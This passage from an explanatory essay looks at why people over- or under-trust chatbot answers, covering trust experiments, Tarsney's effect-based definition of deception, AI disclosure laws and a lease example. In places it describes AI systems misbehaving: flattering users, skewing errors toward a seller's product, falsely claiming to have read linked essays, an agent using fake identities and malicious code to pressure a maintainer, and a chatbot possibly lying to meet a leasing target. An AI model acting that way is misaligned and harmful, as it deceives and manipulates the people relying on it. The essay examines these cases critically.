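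Part of that overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked them to cover the whole range of model confidence, so many were hard for the models. The models answered only 50 to 63 per cent of the questions correctly. A reader who had learned from experience that chatbots usually get trivia right would have trusted them too much in this experiment, though her expectation might have been reasonable elsewhere.

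The other comparison avoids most of this problem. It measures how often a correct answer gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one, if you pick one of each at random. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The models' own confidence scored about 75 per cent on the multiple-choice questions and 78 per cent on the trivia. Readers scored between 59 and 60 per cent, only a little better than chance, even though the models had information that would have helped them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

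Longer explanations made readers more confident. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version had no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Readers trusted the long explanations most and the bare sentences least, but the long explanations made them no better at spotting wrong answers. They scored 54 per cent with the long explanations and 57 per cent with the bare sentences.

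Readers probably take length as a sign of understanding because it is a useful clue when a person is talking. Someone who knows nothing about physics would find it hard to talk for two minutes about the momentum of colliding carts, and would probably reveal their ignorance by trying. But a model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) describes a related "halo effect", in which people who notice one good quality, such as fluency, assume others.

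### Saying "I" and saying "I'm not sure"

Two large experiments give little support to the suggestion that stopping chatbots from calling themselves "I" would reduce misplaced trust. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 people in the United States used an imitation chatbot that called itself either "I" or "the system" and answered in text alone or in text and speech. "I" made the answers seem more accurate in only one of the contexts tested. Adding speech made the system seem more human and its information seem more accurate.

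*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also found no overall effect of "I" among 1,530 adults, but speech again raised perceived accuracy. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, trusted the system least and thought it less human. They were more likely than the others to check what it said about cooking, while the oldest group were more likely to check what it said about medicines and illnesses.

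Stating doubt affects readers more than using "I" does. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. The first person seems to have helped here, perhaps because it attached the doubt to the answer rather than to medicine in general.

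A phrase such as "I am not sure" is only useful if it appears when the answer is doubtful. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching such phrases to the model's own confidence. They had collected readers' ratings of explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure", and they kept only the ratings in which the wording matched that confidence. Both gaps between readers and models became smaller. But the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Readers probably didn't know enough to find a better answer when the model was unsure, so knowing that an answer is doubtful helps most when they can look it up.

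Some systems can mark the individual words a model was unsure about, instead of giving one warning for the whole answer. In an experiment with 192 people and difficult medical questions, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that this level of detail affected how much people relied on an answer and how they checked it.

Expressions of doubt that make readers more careful about a fact may also make them more inclined to see a mind in the chatbot. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites research in which phrases like "I might be wrong" made a chatbot seem more likely to have experiences, as did an emotional tone. *AI models as consciousness attributors* notes that the same cue can raise one person's estimate of that likelihood and lower another's.

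Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, tried to study this over whole conversations by having language models play the users. Most of the personal characteristics the researchers gave these simulated users affected how much of a mind they attributed to the assistant, while the assistant's social style had little effect. The results also depended on which model played the user, so they need to be confirmed with people.

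### Banal deception

The media scholar Simone Natale uses the term "banal deception" for the everyday way media technologies exploit people's habits of perception. Zhan and colleagues apply it to chatbots. On their account, a chatbot can mislead people without having a goal or any idea of what those people believe, because designers place its output in a setting that encourages false beliefs.

For example, ChatGPT promised to read Guinzburg's essays "the same way an editor or agent would". Even if the software had opened every link, this would have been a misleading description of how it works. Stone and Stojnić suggest it would be more accurate to say that the user would get a summary of the statistical patterns that set her writing apart, which nobody would take for an editor's opinion. But a true description doesn't guarantee good advice, and they argue that chatbots need a much fuller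 understanding of their effects on people, as well as mechanisms that make their sentences true.

If the system intends nothing, it isn't obvious who is deceiving the reader. Suppose a supermarket that bakes nothing on the premises has a machine near the entrance that blows out the smell of fresh bread. The machine deceives no one, but if the manager installed it so that customers would think the bread was fresh, he is deceiving them in the traditional sense. If he bought it because sales went up in other branches that had one, and never asked why, he may not have intended any false belief, but he profits from one and could easily find out about it.

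Chatbot companies may be in either position. They choose the conversational voice and the training that rewards pleasing answers, and they can measure which versions people prefer. Nobody at OpenAI decided that Guinzburg should think ChatGPT had read her essays. But if a company knows that its product regularly gives users false beliefs, and doesn't change it because they enjoy it, the company can't defend itself by saying that the software has no intentions.

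Users can also play along knowingly. Stone and Stojnić note that designers of games and interactive stories use the ELIZA effect to make simple programs absorbing, and this is not dishonest when the audience knows what the program is. The effect becomes a problem when someone needs to know what the program can really do.

Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 people about misleading output from ChatGPT and interviewed 12 of them. Participants held developers and hosting platforms responsible, and users to a lesser extent. The most common problems were oversimplified answers, reported by 54 per cent, and outdated information, reported by 42 per cent. "Deceptive" is a poor word for these faults, since an old encyclopedia has both. Interviewees became more careful after noticing a falsehood, but some came to trust ChatGPT more as they found it useful, even though being useful for one task doesn't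 make it accurate at another.

### Judging an answer by its effect

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, the philosopher Tarsney (2024) proposes a test for deception that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. An AI system's statement is deceptive if it tends to move the reader's beliefs about a question further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think it over.

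Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a second-hand car model is reliable. If she read every published test and owners' survey, she would put it at 70 per cent. A chatbot's answer that lowers her estimate to 40 is deceptive by this standard. So is one that raises it to 95, because that is 25 points away from 70 and she started only 20 points away. An answer that brings her to 65 isn't deceptive, even if it contains a small mistake.

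The standard therefore covers statements that are literally true. If a chatbot tells a car buyer only about an award the car won, and leaves out a worse result from a more respected organisation, it may mislead her without saying anything false. Tarsney thinks it reasonable to be stricter with AI than with people, whom we allow to present a product in its best light. People have learned to allow for a salesman's bias, and no salesman can tailor a message to each of a million customers.

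Tarsney deliberately refers to what the reader herself would conclude, not to what is true or rational. Otherwise someone would have to decide which beliefs are correct, and a system could mislead people for their own good. This standard has an awkward consequence when people reason badly. Suppose a man would still believe that a vaccine is dangerous after reading all the evidence. A chatbot that convinces him the vaccine is safe moves him away from the view he would endorse, so its accurate answer counts as deceptive. Tarsney accepts a standard of this kind because he thinks the alternative gives developers and regulators too much power over what people believe.

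Chatbots also often mislead people about things for which no public evidence exists, such as whether ChatGPT had opened Guinzburg's link. The standard can handle such claims only if "available information" includes the company's own data.

Testing a model directly would require comparing what many people believe before reading its answers, after reading them, and after a long investigation of each question. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of work for a single model. He suggests training separate "defensive" AI systems to add missing context to AI-generated statements. He also suggests requiring published AI content to include the model's name, the prompt and the unedited output, so that readers could see, for example, that the prompt had asked for a glowing review. But a defensive system could have the same faults as the system it checks, so it would need independent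 testing too.

### Telling people that it is a machine

Lawmakers have mostly asked for a simpler measure, which is telling people when they are dealing with AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know this, unless it is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and careful person. This duty began to apply on 2 August 2026.

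California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. It excludes bots that businesses use only for tasks such as customer service. If a reasonable user might think that a companion chatbot is human, its operator must state clearly that it isn't. If the operator knows that a user is a child, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and suggest a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. An older California law, SB 1001, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

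These rules can prevent people from falsely believing that they are talking to a person, which matters for fraud and for lonely people who might otherwise think they had found a friend. But there is much less reason to think that disclosure prevents the mistakes people make about systems they know to be artificial. Everyone in the consciousness surveys knew they were being asked about ChatGPT. *The Embodied Hijack* cites experiments in which people kept perceiving a mind after researchers told them the system was artificial, and a review that found that users ascribe beliefs and intentions to systems they admit have none.

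A general label can also reduce trust in accurate text. In experiments that Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2024, people rated headlines as less accurate when they were labeled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false. Such a label doesn't help readers tell good answers from bad ones, because it applies equally to both.

Guinzburg knew from the start that she was using ChatGPT, so she would have learned nothing from a notice saying so. She needed a notice saying "This page did not load", which neither law specifically requires.

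How companies present their products may also matter. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that describing models as companions changes which mental capacities people think the models have. A company could therefore follow the disclosure rules in its small print while its advertising encourages the opposite impression.

### Trusting too much and dismissing too much

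Someone who takes fluent text as the work of a careful and honest writer will check it too little. She may send an agent the wrong essay, or accept a repair that never happened. Yan and colleagues also link the belief that a chatbot has mental states to emotional dependence and, in extreme cases, to psychological harm. A user who thinks a chatbot cares about her may follow advice she would question from a stranger.

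People who know how language models work sometimes make the opposite mistake. They conclude that because a chatbot only predicts text, its errors need no further explanation, which can lead them to expect random errors. But in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, the trained chatbots' errors mostly favoured the product the customer was asking about. A customer who expected random errors might compare ten products and trust the overall impression, even though the errors would have added up instead of cancelling out.

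Dismissing the output as mere text also makes it easier to overlook its effects. The fake identities that an agent used to pressure a software maintainer were text, and so was the malicious code. Saying "it only predicts text" can also excuse the company, by making a pattern that the company's training produced sound like a fact of nature.

The sceptic may also ignore useful warnings, such as a chatbot's statement that it couldn't open a file, even when acting on them would take almost no effort.

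A reader can avoid both mistakes without deciding whether the chatbot has a mind. She can ask how often answers like this one are right, which way they tend to be wrong, and who benefits from the errors.

### One wrong answer about a dog

Suppose a woman is about to rent a flat and gives the letting agency's chatbot a copy of the lease. She writes that she has already chosen a puppy and asks whether she can keep it there. The chatbot answers that pets are fine, but clause 14 of the lease forbids them.

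The chatbot may have overlooked the clause in a long document. It may have flattered her, since she had made clear what she was hoping for. Or it may have misled her strategically, because the agency had given it a target for signed leases. Different precautions would protect her in each case:

| Precaution | If it was an error | If it was flattery | If it was strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again in a new conversation | Helps if the error varies from one run to another | Helps little if she mentions the puppy again | Helps little, since the target is the same |
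| Ask without revealing the answer she wants | Helps little | Often helps | Helps little if the chatbot still knows what would lose the sale |
| Paste in clause 14 alone | Usually helps | May help, but a model can know a fact and still deny it | Makes the lie harder to keep up, but can't rule out a new one |
| Ask a chatbot from another company | Helps unless both make the same error | Helps little if its training also rewarded agreement | Helps if it doesn't have the agency's target |
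| Read the lease or ask the landlord in writing | Works | Works | Works |

Asking again is the easiest of these, but how much it helps depends heavily on the cause of the error. If the chatbot overlooks clause 14 in one run out of five, and the runs are independent, the chance that it will do so three times in a row is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. But if the mention of the puppy produces the "yes", she could get three reassuring answers and become more confident without being any better informed.

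For a single important question, she should therefore use the check that works regardless of the cause. Companies can't read every lease for their users, so they have to find the cause and fix it.

How people describe the answer also affects whom they blame. If they call it an error, they will ask whether the agency tested its chatbot, and perhaps why the woman didn't read her own lease. If they call it flattery, they will look at the company that trained the model, and at the users and raters whose approval it was trained to win. If they call it a lie, they are likely to blame the chatbot, which can't compensate her for the deposit she loses. The obvious party to hold responsible would be the agency that set the target, which also gains most if people blame the chatbot instead.
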